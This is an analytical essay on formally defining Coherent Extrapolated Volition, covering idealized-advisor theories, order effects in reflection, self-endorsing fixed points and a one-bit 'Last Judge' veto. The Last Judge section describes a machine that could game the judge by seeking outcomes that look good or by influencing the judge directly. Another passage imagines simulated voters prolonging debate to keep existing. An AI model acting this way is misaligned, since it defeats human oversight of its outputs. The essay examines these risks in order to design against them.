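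A formal definition of extrapolation would also need a reason for letting the higher-order wish win. Fred wants to kill Steve but also wants not to be hateful, and both desires are his own. Arbital acknowledges that its condition of better self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. Adding higher-order wishes also doesn't always make the result more definite. Yudkowsky notes that if someone is undecided about what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty can spread to millions of later decisions.

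The stopping time $T$ has no obvious value. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any finite $T$ seems open to improvement, and letting $T$ go to infinity helps only if the person's views settle down.

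The readout $R$ matters even when $s^*$ is fixed. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts. Their fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, so copying that self's choices gives bad advice. Muehlhauser and Williamson use this case to explain why philosophers moved from asking what the informed self would want to asking what it would *advise*. Advice could still mean a spoken judgment, a choice made on the person's behalf or a utility function, and these may conflict. The informed self might sincerely say the piano money should go to charity, then buy the piano when handed the money.

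### Two arguments in two orders

The formula contains a schedule, and changing its order can change the result. An ideal reasoner reaches the same final beliefs whichever of two pieces of evidence arrives first, because probability theory gives them the same joint probability in either order. There is no such guarantee for values, as a small invented example shows.

Nora is deciding what share of her spare income to give to strangers, with the rest going to her family, and her current view is 50%. She will hear an argument from impartiality for giving 90% and an argument from loyalty for giving 10%. If an argument's figure is within 50 points of her view when she hears it, she is persuaded and moves halfway towards that figure. If it is further away, she decides that an argument with such an extreme conclusion must contain a mistake, and she keeps her view.

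If Nora hears the case for impartiality first, she moves from 50% to 70%. The loyalty position, 10%, is now 60 points away, so she rejects it and stays at 70%. If she hears the case for loyalty first, she moves to 30%, rejects the case for impartiality and stays there. In both cases she has heard the same two arguments.

More time for reflection widens the gap. If each Nora keeps going over the two arguments, the first moves to 80%, then 85%, and approaches 90%, while the second approaches 10%.

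Nora's stubbornness resembles that of real people, who do treat an absurd conclusion as evidence against an argument. So do philosophers who look for *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which general principles and judgments about particular cases fit together. The order of the arguments would still matter if Nora weren't stubborn. If she always moves halfway, she ends at 40% when she hears about impartiality first (50, 70, 40) and at 60% when she hears about loyalty first (50, 30, 60), because the last argument now has the advantage. If she keeps alternating between them, her view eventually swings between about 37% and 63%, so it depends on when the extrapolation stops.

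Under some rules for responding to arguments, order doesn't matter. Nora could average her starting view and the two recommendations with equal weight, which gives 50% in either order. But Nora doesn't think that way, so a definition that imposed this rule on her would extrapolate the views of someone who reasons differently.

### What a definition can do about order

A definition can fix the order, say with impartiality first, and then Nora's extrapolated view is 70%. This gives an exact answer, but whoever sets the order has in effect chosen between 70% and 30%. With many inputs, nobody could examine every possible order. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 orders, and twenty have more than $10^{18}$.

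Averaging over orders avoids favouring any one order, but the average of 70% and 30% is 50%, which is Nora's view before she heard anything and not the view of either informed Nora. Many choices, such as whether to have children, have no midpoint, so the definition would have to average utilities instead. Suppose each Nora scores an amount by how close it is to her own ideal, so that $U_{70}(x) = -|x - 70|$ and $U_{30}(x) = -|x - 30|$. The average score is then tied for every amount from 30% to 70%. Doubling $U_{70}$ changes none of the first Nora's preferences, but it makes 70% the unique winner. The result therefore depends on how each function is scaled, which the preferences do not determine. Muehlhauser and Williamson observe that comparing one person's scores at different times raises the same difficulty as comparing scores between people.

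The cautious option is to keep only the rankings that all orders share. Let $U_\pi$ be Nora's utility function after she hears the arguments in order $\pi$, and rank $x$ above $y$ only if $U_\pi(x) > U_\pi(y)$ for every $\pi$. Both Noras think that 30% is better than any smaller amount and that 70% is better than any larger one. Between 30% and 70% they never agree on which of two amounts is better, so the definition gives no ranking there. It needs no common scale and no favoured order, but it gives no guidance to a machine that has to choose between amounts in that range. Longer reflection widens the range, since the two Noras who keep going over the arguments end up agreeing on no rankings between 10% and 90%.

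Unanimity is also fragile. If a single order among millions turned Nora into someone who wanted to eat bricks, that version of her could block almost everything. Requiring 95% agreement instead would fix that but add a free parameter. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. If he is right, a definition of this kind would at least rule out a large class of bad outcomes. It also fits best with Yudkowsky's wish to keep options open where extrapolations diverge, though he did not say how to weight the possibilities.

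### Ideal advisors

Philosophers encountered these problems when trying to define what is good for a person. Actual desires are a poor standard. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. In 1979, Richard Brandt tied a person's utility to what they would desire if fully informed. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would "want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati later named such accounts *Ideal Advisor* theories.

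Railton's definition partly describes the changes in the extrapolation function (full and vivid information, no errors) and its readout (what the informed self wants the actual self to want). It gives no order for the changes and no stopping time.

An objection to a theory of extrapolation might show that nothing meets the theory's conditions, that many things do, or that what meets them isn't worth following. Only the first kind of objection would prevent a formal definition.

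Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". One of his arguments, if it succeeds, does show that the conditions are unsatisfiable. Applied to Fred, who could live many different lives, it goes roughly like this:

1. What is best for Fred is what his fully informed self would choose for him.
2. To choose, that self has to know what each possible life is like.
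3. Fred can learn what some lives are like only by living them.
4. Living one life can leave him unable to experience another without bias. For example, a Fred who has spent decades as a city lawyer can't then find out what it is like never to have heard of cities.
5. So the informed self must forget each life before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end.
6. Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so the judge may still misjudge it. The whole procedure might also drive the judge insane.
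7. So there may be no one who is able to make the choice.

One could also require the judge to be sane, but the procedure might not produce anyone who is both sane and still enough like Fred to speak for him.

Several replies attack a particular premise. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis that Gwern summarizes, rejects the third premise, arguing that a judge can assess a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person who lives it. Yudkowsky argues similarly in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post. He is sure that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. Living a life is therefore not always the best way to judge it. He would rather have the AI model how his present values judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied.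 The heroin example shows convincingly that some first-hand verdicts deserve no weight, but Yudkowsky needs a broader claim. A definition would still have to separate heroin from parenthood, which also changes what people value. Yudkowsky admits that his approach moves the difficulty to constructing the judge.

Gwern disputes the assumption in Sobel's argument that the judge must never be wrong. He first strengthens the argument with Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. If a life can contain any computation, no judge could evaluate every life correctly. But the same reasoning would count against almost any moral theory, since a deontologist might have to work out whether some strange program is a person. Gwern concludes that the argument proves too much and that a standard need not be infallible.

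Muehlhauser and Williamson defend CEV in a similar way. Ideal Advisor theorists try to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so their accounts need a plausible answer in every case. Muehlhauser and Williamson treat CEV for a single person, which they call Personal CEV, only as a technique for finding out what is good for that person. It needs to be just accurate enough that people end up somewhere nice to live.

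This makes errors tolerable in an estimate, but a machine that maximizes $U$ will pursue whatever $U$ rewards, even where $U$ is wrong about Fred. A reader's comment on Gwern's essay quotes a passage by David Enoch (2005) that sharpens the difficulty. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Fred's good is independent of the extrapolation, improving his conditions makes sense as a way to find it, but we still need an account of what that good is. If the extrapolation determines his good, the choice of "better" conditions needs some other justification. The commenter isn't sure that this objection matters for CEV, but it seems to apply to any version that treats the output as correct by definition, even though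 the function remains well defined.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that Fred's informed self will change its views over time, so the adviser at time $t$ may disagree with the adviser at $t + 1$. On this objection, any choice of stopping time $t$ looks arbitrary, though each choice still gives a definition.

Muehlhauser and Williamson respond with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates several versions of Fred, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another over what to do. This lets the many voices reach one decision, and no member needs amnesia because none has to live several lives. But no member will have enough experience to compare every life, and if most of the possible lives would drive Fred mad, a random selection could produce a mad majority. One commenter on the post worries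 that members might prolong the debate to stay in existence, or vote for whatever would make Fred turn out like them. The parliament avoids favouring a single time, but it adds the members, the voting rule and the terms of trade as free parameters. Until someone specifies these, it is a family of definitions rather than a single one.

Sobel's remaining objection is that a fully informed Fred, used to an existence far richer than ours, might decide that the actual Fred would be better off dead, much as someone might feel about their own life after severe brain damage. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament doesn't clearly avoid this. Yudkowsky traces the problem to people judging outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, with losses weighing about twice as much as equal gains. Suppose the informed Fred is used to a well-being of 100 and the actual Fred's life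 is worth 40. If the informed Fred counts that life as a loss of 60 and doubles it, he scores the life at −120, and death may look better if he scores death at 0. If he scores the life by its level, 40 is better than 0. Judgments that shift with the starting point can already lead people into circular preferences, so Yudkowsky thinks any extrapolation would have to convert them into judgments of outcomes anyway. This repair is plausible, but it is another change to Fred that the schedule has to include.

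### Whether the informed self has authority

Rosati (1995) asks why the actual person should heed what they would want under better conditions. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories generally, that the standard for judging a life must not be completely alien to the ends of the person living it.

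In the part of her argument about authority, Beaulieu (1997) says that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivational system, meaning the desires and dispositions they happen to have. But people also have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these can conflict with that system. A very competitive person may want to become gentle. More information might only make them better at competing, and they could reasonably deny that the result represents them.

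Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of the motivational system, so an account that includes them can address questions about what kind of person to be. CEV already includes ideals in the extrapolation with the phrase "were more the people we wished we were", so the reply helps CEV more than it helps a theory that only adds information. But the reply leaves open how much weight the ideals should have against the competitive streak, the same gap that the example of Fred and Steve exposed.

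Even if Rosati is right, the function still exists, but her objection bears on whether anyone should want a machine to maximize it. This matters a lot for CEV because its appeal depends on people recognizing the result as in some sense their own wish.

### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Carlsmith, who had treated something like the Ideal Advisor view as his best guess about ethics, raises three problems for it.

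He reaches the charge of *circularity* by asking what could pick out the right procedure. The facts alone can't. If knowing something about the world doesn't tell Fred what to want for its own sake, knowing everything won't either, and the fully informed Fred will still have to settle his conflicting desires somehow. Fred's present opinions about procedure may conflict too, and treating them as final would mean that he could never be mistaken about them. That leaves the procedure Fred would choose if he were idealized, and nobody can say which procedure that is without already having a way to idealize him. A definition that simply refers to itself in this way fails to pick anything out. This is a real obstacle, but only to definitions that leave the procedure to be chosen by the procedure. A fixed schedule $C$ has no circle in it, whatever else is wrong with it. (Whether people's own standards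 can choose the schedule without a vicious circle is the problem that CEV's last two clauses raise.)

*Indeterminacy* is Nora's problem on a larger scale. The same person might arrive at different values depending on which books they read, in what order, or even what they ate for breakfast. Carlsmith considers two replies. One is to hope that most reasonable procedures converge. The other is to tolerate some vagueness, as we do when we call people bald without knowing exactly how many hairs are too many. Convergence is an empirical claim about human minds, and nobody has tested it for extrapolation as extensive as CEV requires. Tolerating vagueness works well for a person who wants general guidance, but a machine that maximizes a number needs the vagueness resolved or a rule for acting despite it.

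The charge of *passivity* is the least familiar. Suppose Fred should do whatever he would do with full information, and he now has it. When he asks what to do, the answer is whatever he would do in exactly this situation, which is to try to do what he should. If $x$ is his choice, the theory requires only that $x = x$, which every choice satisfies. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose without trying to match a further standard. He adds that people may reject what their idealized selves would want. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that nothing forced the friend to accept that self's authority.

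A formal definition should avoid the circularity of $x = x$. If a simulated Fred believes that the right answer is whatever he ends up answering, he has nothing to reason from, so he should be asked what he wants, or asked to choose, rather than asked to predict the definition's output. Better wording can't answer Carlsmith's wider point. If part of what Fred values is still undecided, whoever sets $C$, $T$ and $R$ makes part of that decision, and Fred may object that it was his to make.

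## Self-endorsement: letting the definition choose its own rules

Yudkowsky tries to give that decision back to Fred with the last two clauses of the 2004 formula, *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, which let people's own wishes govern the procedure. He regards the first of these clauses as a special case of the rule that the AI should be consistent under reflection. He lists it separately only because the AI has to apply it earlier, determining whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before working out what that volition calls for.

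One map covers both clauses. Let $P$ be the set of possible procedures, where each procedure $p$ fixes the changes $C$, the duration $T$, the readout $R$ and the combining rule $A$. Let $F(p)$ be the procedure that people would choose after $p$ had extrapolated them. A procedure endorses itself if

$$F(p) = p,$$

and mathematicians call such a $p$ a *fixed point* of $F$.

$F(p)$ has to describe what people would choose if they were free to. Yudkowsky guesses that extrapolated humanity might adopt a bill of rights that binds every later system, even if people change their minds. A procedure that forbade its own repeal in this way would stay in force whether or not the people it extrapolated still wanted it.

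### One fixed point, several or none

With only two procedures, $a$ and $b$, the map can take four forms.

| $F(a)$ | $F(b)$ | Self-endorsing | Result of applying $F$ repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | ends at $a$ |
| $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | ends at $b$ |
| $a$ | $b$ | both | stays where it starts |
| $b$ | $a$ | neither | alternates for ever |

Nora, who is deciding how much to give to strangers, could produce the third row. Procedure $a$ presents the argument from impartiality first and leaves her at 70%, while procedure $b$ presents the argument from loyalty first and leaves her at 30%. After $a$, she might well decide that the argument from impartiality should come first, and after $b$, that the argument from loyalty should. Each procedure then endorses itself, and Nora's extrapolated view depends on which one the programmers started with.

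For the fourth row, suppose $a$ gives Fred one year to reflect and $b$ gives him fifty. After one year, Fred feels he has barely begun and asks for fifty. After fifty, he thinks the long seclusion has cut him off from the person he was supposed to speak for, and he recommends one year, so neither procedure is self-endorsing.

In a finite set of procedures, applying $F$ repeatedly must eventually return to an earlier procedure, so the sequence ends at a fixed point or in a cycle, sometimes depending on where it starts. If $F(a) = b$, $F(b) = b$, $F(c) = d$ and $F(d) = c$, then the sequence from $a$ reaches the self-endorsing procedure $b$, but the sequence from $c$ alternates between $c$ and $d$ forever. In an infinite set, the sequence may never repeat. For example, if every extrapolated Fred asks for one more year than he had, $T$ grows without limit.

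$F$ may also have no fixed point when the set of procedures is large. If someone filled in $F$ at random for $n$ procedures, it would have one fixed point on average, but the chance of having none would be $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which is 25% for two procedures and about 37% for a large number. People wouldn't choose procedures at random, so these figures don't estimate anything about CEV, but they show that self-endorsement needs some special reason to occur.

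Allowing mixtures of procedures guarantees a fixed point in some cases, but the fixed point may not be useful. Suppose the AI uses Fred's one-year procedure with probability $x$ and the fifty-year procedure otherwise. Each procedure leads Fred to ask for the other, so he asks for the one-year procedure with probability $F(x) = 1 - x$, which has a fixed point at $x = 1/2$. But the resulting Fred still rejects whichever procedure the AI used.

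A stronger condition would remove the difficulty. If $F$ always shrinks the distance between two procedures by at least some fixed proportion, then, under a mild technical condition, it has exactly one fixed point, and every starting procedure leads to it. To use this result, someone would have to define a distance between procedures and show that disagreements about the starting procedure shrink with each round, which they don't in Nora's case.

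### Iteration without circularity

Yudkowsky came close to this formulation when a correspondent suggested giving more weight to the wise. He replied that the order of evaluation "cannot be recursive", although it can "iterate into a steady state". Nobody can ask which definition of the made-up word "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier, because the word has no meaning yet. But Fred can ask which definition of wisdom he would choose if he knew more and thought faster. The answer gives a first definition, and the AI can then work out which second definition Fred would choose if he were wise by the first.

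Yudkowsky permits the sequence $p_0$, $p_1 = F(p_0)$, $p_2 = F(p_1)$, …, provided that the programmers can state $p_0$ without using $F$. He doesn't permit the equation $F(p) = p$ as the whole definition. This restriction is sensible because the equation may have no solution or several, so it may not define a single $p$. The sequence has a definite first step, and each later step depends only on the one before.

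The restriction doesn't specify who chooses in each round. The AI could return to present-day Fred every time and extrapolate him under the latest procedure. Or it could continue with the Fred it has already extrapolated, which seems to be what Yudkowsky means, since he mentions a wiser self making the next choice and keeping track of the increasing distance. On the first reading, a two-step cycle repeats forever without change. On the second, Fred keeps changing, so he might break out of the cycle, but he may also stop endorsing a procedure he endorsed in the previous round. Formalizing the definition would require choosing one of these readings. It would also require a rule for sequences that never settle, and Yudkowsky's requirement that the AI fail safely suggests stopping after a set number of rounds.

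### More than one endpoint

If different starting definitions lead to different endpoints, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting and final procedures and estimate which ones humane philosophers would prefer. But the AI would need some procedure to extrapolate those philosophers' preferences, and the result could depend on which procedure it used. If several endpoints remain, he accepts any that is a "Nice Place to Live", adding that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also affect humanity's destiny.

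Calling the output humanity's volition would then be questionable. The name is harmless if the endpoints differ only in their code and recommend the same actions. But if they recommend different actions, as Nora's do, the output depends on $p_0$ as well as on humanity, and an accurate description would be "what humanity endorses when extrapolation starts from $p_0$".

Yudkowsky could reply that Fred's actual opinions at sixty also depend on whom he happened to meet at twenty, and they are still his. That is fair for chance influences, but the programmers choose $p_0$ deliberately, and if they could foresee the endpoints, they could choose among them. His defence also relies on the endpoint being nice, which requires a standard. A self-endorsing procedure is likely to pass if each endpoint supplies its own standard, but if present-day people supply it, their judgment becomes part of the definition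 too.

Elsewhere in the essay he makes the weaker claim that CEV has no moral authority and "sorta reflects humanity in an odd but useful way". Accepting several endpoints is compatible with that claim, but not with there being a single fact about what humanity wants. A more cautious definition would act only on what all the endpoints share, but someone would still have to specify which starting procedures are satisfactory.

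### How much self-endorsement proves

A procedure that turned Fred into a fanatic could easily produce a fanatic who approved of it. The LessWrong essay *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* illustrates this worry with an imaginary mind called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if it produces Dave. If the designers require every extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it, Dave passes. A thoughtful version of Fred might notice that the requirement favours minds like Dave, object to the procedure for that reason, and be disqualified, which could leave Dave to represent Fred.

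This is a strong argument against searching a large set of procedures for any that endorse themselves. It is weaker against iterating from one carefully chosen start, because the AI then never examines most of the bad candidates. But some of the bias remains, because the sequence moves on whenever people find fault with the current procedure and stops when they don't. It could therefore pass through several procedures that leave people critical of the procedure and settle on one that leaves them complacent about it.

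Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a precise result about a similar test. Suppose nine people rank three outcomes. Four rank them $x, y, z$, three rank them $y, x, z$, and two rank them $z, y, x$. Plurality voting counts only first choices and selects $x$, with four votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and selects $y$ by 12 points to 11 for $x$ and 4 for $z$. Now suppose the nine people use plurality voting to choose between the two rules, and each person prefers the rule whose result they like better. Five of them prefer $y$ to $x$, so plurality voting selects the Borda count, or $F(\text{plurality}) = \text{Borda}$ in the notation above. If they use the Borda count to choose between the rules instead, it selects itself.

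Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that no acceptable rule always selects itself. Among rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships select themselves whatever the preferences and whichever finite set of rival rules they face. A dictatorship selects itself because only the dictator's ranking counts, and no rival rule can give the dictator anything better than a first choice.

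The theorem doesn't rule out a self-endorsing CEV. CEV needs a procedure that endorses itself given the people who actually exist, whereas Koray's condition covers every possible set of preferences. The voters in his model also judge a rule only by its result, while real people might value a rule for its fairness. For rules of this type, the theorem does rule out a guarantee of self-endorsement before anyone knows people's preferences. *Self-selective social choice functions*, a follow-up paper, adds a constitution that excludes inefficient rules in advance. The test is then easier to pass because there are fewer competing rules, but it depends on a constitution that someone has to write.

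Philosophers have also built a fixed-point model of reflective equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes this equilibrium as the result of going back and forth between a person's commitments on a topic and a theory that systematizes them. In the computational version in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021), the revisions balance loyalty to the original commitments against how well the theory accounts for the current ones and how systematic it is. The process always reaches a fixed point, according to *computational philosophy projects*, the research group DebateLab@KIT's summary of its work.

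That guarantee doesn't apply to CEV. A process with finitely many positions must stop if every step raises the same score, because it can never revisit a position. In CEV, each round may replace the standard the next round uses to judge procedures, so there may be no single score that every round raises.

The process can also stop without succeeding. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a report on simulations of the model and three variants, found that only a rather low share of the fixed points were full equilibrium states, the model's ideal. All the variants did well at producing consistent commitments, but their performance on the other tests depended on how the researchers set up the simulation.

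### When the output changes the future

A second loop is the problem that Yudkowsky was still working on in 2004: the AI's actions change the future wishes it is predicting. Let $V(a)$ be the wishes people will have if the AI takes action $a$, and let $G(v)$ be the action that best serves wishes $v$. The AI is then looking for an action with

$$a = G(V(a)).$$

This equation has no solution for the person who would reject a banana if given one and complain if denied one. With the blissful drug in box A, both actions solve the equation, because Fred will be glad of whichever he gets, the drug or the diamond. The equation therefore gives no reason to favour the diamond.

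One way to break the loop is to predict what people would want if the AI did nothing. But Arbital points out that, without the AI, everyone might accidentally bliss themselves out within a thousand years while trying to modify their own brains. The AI would then be following wishes produced by that accident.

It is better to settle who judges before considering any action. The AI first extrapolates people in a model that its actions can't affect. It then predicts the consequences of each action, including any regrets, and asks the same extrapolated people to compare them. They can reject the drug even though it would make Fred content. This order removes the circularity from $a = G(V(a))$, and the schematic formula for CEV already has this structure. A subtler dependence remains, because extrapolated people who know everything the AI knows will also know that their answers take effect, and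 they may answer strategically.

### The Last Judge

Even a well-ordered definition may contain a mistake, so Yudkowsky considers an outside check. The programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. He isn't sure a finished theory would need one.

Yudkowsky also saw a serious drawback to a veto, which is that it could block real moral progress. He thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies people today. Most abolitionists of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from interracial marriage if shown the America of 2000, and might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. But without a check, a programming error could go unnoticed until it was too late, as in an Arbital example where Greeks virtuously refuse to look at their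 machine's output, which turns out to be paperclips.

A single-bit verdict limits how far the judge can steer the outcome. Yudkowsky's rule for programmers is that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". Repeated vetoes blur this distinction, because programmers who try again after each refusal are selecting among outcomes. He would allow about three attempts, or 1.6 bits of influence ($\log_2 3$). Sixteen attempts would give four bits. Arbital suggests closing off other channels so that only the verdict reaches the programmers if the judge says no, perhaps by putting the volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off on a 0.

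If the objective rewards a verdict of 1 from the judge, the judge's present opinions become part of the definition of humanity's volition, and the machine has a reason to find outcomes that look good to the judge or to influence the judge directly. It seems better to keep a human judge outside the formula, as a test of whether the programmers have built the machine they intended. The machine's design must then ensure that it doesn't optimize for passing the test. Even so, a one-bit verdict can't show whether the judge has found a malfunction or is horrified by a correct answer.

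Arbital's other check, an up-or-down vote by the extrapolated contributors to the project, is clearly inside the definition because the AI computes it. Yudkowsky tries to keep the vote from influencing the result being voted on. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes that concern from the extrapolation. This addresses the strategic answers, but it is one more change to people's minds that they may not have wanted.

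An extrapolated judge can also share the flaws of the thing it judges. In an example from *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a mistaken assumption about human minds leads the designers to extrapolate something slightly different from the person they meant. The result is intelligent enough to realize that it didn't come from a human, feels that it has no right to interfere with a human project, and so approves everything. The original person doesn't understand the problem, and the AI has no reason to object, because the faulty definitions are its goal. The example is contrived, but a check that uses the same extrapolation as the objective may miss any error in that extrapolation. An unextrapolated judge doesn't depend on the extrapolation, but has to assess a future that may be beyond present human understanding.

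## Coherence: measuring agreement between extrapolated wishes

Even if extrapolation gives every person on Earth a definite set of wishes, CEV acts only where those wishes cohere. A formal version therefore needs a measure of how much they agree and a rule for what to do when they don't.

### The 2004 rules

Yudkowsky counts strong agreement between extrapolated wishes as coherence only if the wishes show little muddle or spread and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. The word "actively" suggests that people who don't care either way have no effect.

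Yudkowsky thought coherence should depend on how strong and clear preferences are, not only on how many people share them. In his example, a minor and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He also thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

Other rules turn coherence into *influence*, meaning what the AI does on people's behalf. The AI needs more agreement for actions that take more influence. Ruling out a narrow slice of the possible futures takes little influence, so the narrower the slice, the less agreement the AI needs. Steering into a slice takes more influence, and therefore more agreement, the narrower the slice is.

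The essay gives no way to measure a slice, but information theory does. If a certain disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening without the AI, ruling it out takes about 0.0014 bits of influence ($\log_2 (1000/999)$). Guaranteeing one particular outcome with the same chance takes about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000$), nearly 7,000 times as much. This measure fits Yudkowsky's rule well, but it requires predicting what would happen without the AI.

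Distance, muddle and spread weaken a "do this" faster than they weaken a "don't". Yudkowsky thinks that if people's distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake, this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. As an invented example, if each step of distance halved the weight of a "do this" and cut the weight of a "don't" by a tenth, then after five steps the "do this" would keep about 3% of its weight and the "don't" would keep 59%. Any other pair of rates would fit the essay equally well, as long as the "do this" loses weight faster.

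### A candidate formula

Many formulas fit the 2004 rules, which Yudkowsky soon withdrew from the initial dynamic. The one below is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky never proposed it. Let $h_i$ be the strength of person $i$'s wish, from 0 to 1, and let $q_i$ be its clarity, which is 1 for a wish with no muddle or spread and 0 for a hopelessly confused one. The coherence of a proposal is then

$$K = \sum_{i\ \text{for}} h_i q_i \;-\; k \sum_{j\ \text{against}} h_j q_j,$$

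where $k$ is the extra weight on opposition. The AI acts if $K$ is above zero.

Consider 100 people and a proposal to dam a river. Sixty are in favour, with strength 0.4 and clarity 0.5, so their total is $60 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 12$. Ten are against, with strength 0.9 and clarity 1, for a total of 9. The other thirty are indifferent. If $k = 1$, the score is $12 - 9 = +3$ and the AI builds the dam. If $k = 2$, the score is $12 - 18 = -6$ and it doesn't.

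Yudkowsky's rule that countering should be easier than creating requires only that $k$ be greater than 1. In this example the result changes at $k = 4/3$, so a programmer following the rule could choose 1.2 and get a dam, or choose 1.5 and get none.

Other choices matter just as much. Coherence is supposed to rise with strength, but squaring the strengths satisfies that too. The supporters then total 4.8 and the opponents 8.1, and the dam fails even at $k = 1$. There is also the question of how high the score must be. A total of 3 means something different among 100 people than among eight billion, so the definition should probably use an average. At $k = 1$, the average is 0.03 over all 100 people and about 0.043 over the 70 who care. If the AI needs an average of at least 0.04, the fate of the dam depends on whether the indifferent count in the denominator. (The formula also assumes that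 a strength of 0.4 means the same thing in different people, which is a serious problem for any rule that combines wishes by strength.)

The opponents' wish, "Leave the river alone", can also be scored as a proposal. It has 9 in favour and 12 against, so it scores $-3$ at $k = 1$ and $-15$ at $k = 2$. At $k = 2$, then, neither building the dam nor leaving the river alone is coherent. One of the two must still happen, and which one depends on what the AI does when nothing is coherent.

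### Unanimity and defaults

A stricter rule drops strengths, clarities and $k$. The AI ranks outcome $x$ above outcome $y$ only if at least one extrapolated person prefers $x$ and nobody prefers $y$. The same rule was used earlier to keep only the rankings shared by every ordering of Nora's arguments. Applied to different people, it again gives only a partial ranking.

The rule is easy to state exactly but gives every individual a veto. One person who sincerely wanted everyone else to suffer could block any improvement to other people's lives. Such people may be rare, but one among billions would be enough. In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a population in which 1% would prefer to create hell for everyone but themselves.

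A definition that uses unanimity also has to say what the AI does with the pairs that unanimity can't rank. This default can change the outcome even when the people, their wishes and the unanimity rule stay the same. For example, extrapolation might change nobody's mind about slavery in a society of slaveholders and slaves. If the default is the present state of affairs, freeing the slaves requires the slaveholders' consent, so slavery continues. If the default is instead that everyone is free, slavery ends, because enslaving people requires their consent.

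Leaving things to run as they would have without the AI isn't neutral either. As Hibbard pointed out, somebody else might then build a worse machine.

Arbital suggests several defaults. For example, if nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent that and leave the choice of toppings alone. This works for pizza because people can each choose their own, but not for whether to dam a river, where everyone has to share one outcome.

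In another example, two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you look for a kind that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide whose preference to follow. This is a sensible way to treat friends, but the coin flip goes beyond acting on agreement because it gives both people the same chance regardless of how much each cares.

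When extrapolation could lead to several outcomes, Yudkowsky's default is to keep good enough options open. But some options exclude others. The AI can't preserve both the option of an untouched galaxy and everyone's freedom to start settling it tomorrow. And while the AI waits, people who would have wanted to live longer may die. To decide which options to keep open, the AI has to judge which ones matter, which is what people disagreed about.

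### Why wishes might cohere

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect more agreement after extrapolation than before it. The first is that much present disagreement comes from things extrapolation is supposed to remove. People guess differently about simple facts or reason badly. They act on impulses that would matter less if they were more the people they wished to be, or make decisions they wouldn't want their volition to include.

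The second reason is that hatred tends to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, he writes, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their hostile wishes point in opposite directions. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes point the same way. He compares these wishes to the photons in a laser, which reinforce each other because they are in step.

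The candidate formula allows a rough test of this idea. Suppose two groups of 40 people, A and B, hate each other, and 20 other people wish everybody well. Each member of A and B wants to harm the other group, and to protect and benefit their own, with strength 0.5. The 20 well-wishers care about everyone with strength 0.2, and all the wishes are perfectly clear. A proposal to harm group A then has 20 in favour, all from group B, and 24 against, with 20 from group A and 4 from the well-wishers. Its score is $20 - 24k$, which is negative for any $k$ of 1 or more. The same is true of a proposal to harm group B, so the AI harms nobody.

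A proposal to help group A gets $20 + 4 = 24$ in favour and 20 against, because group B would rather see its enemies suffer. The score is $24 - 20k$. At $k = 1$ this is $+4$, so goodwill outweighs hatred, as Yudkowsky hoped. But at $k = 2$ it is $-16$. Counting opposition more heavily is meant as a caution, but it also gives people who hate a group a fairly effective veto on helping it. A proposal to help both groups at once might do better, but only if people value their own group's benefit more than they resent the other's.

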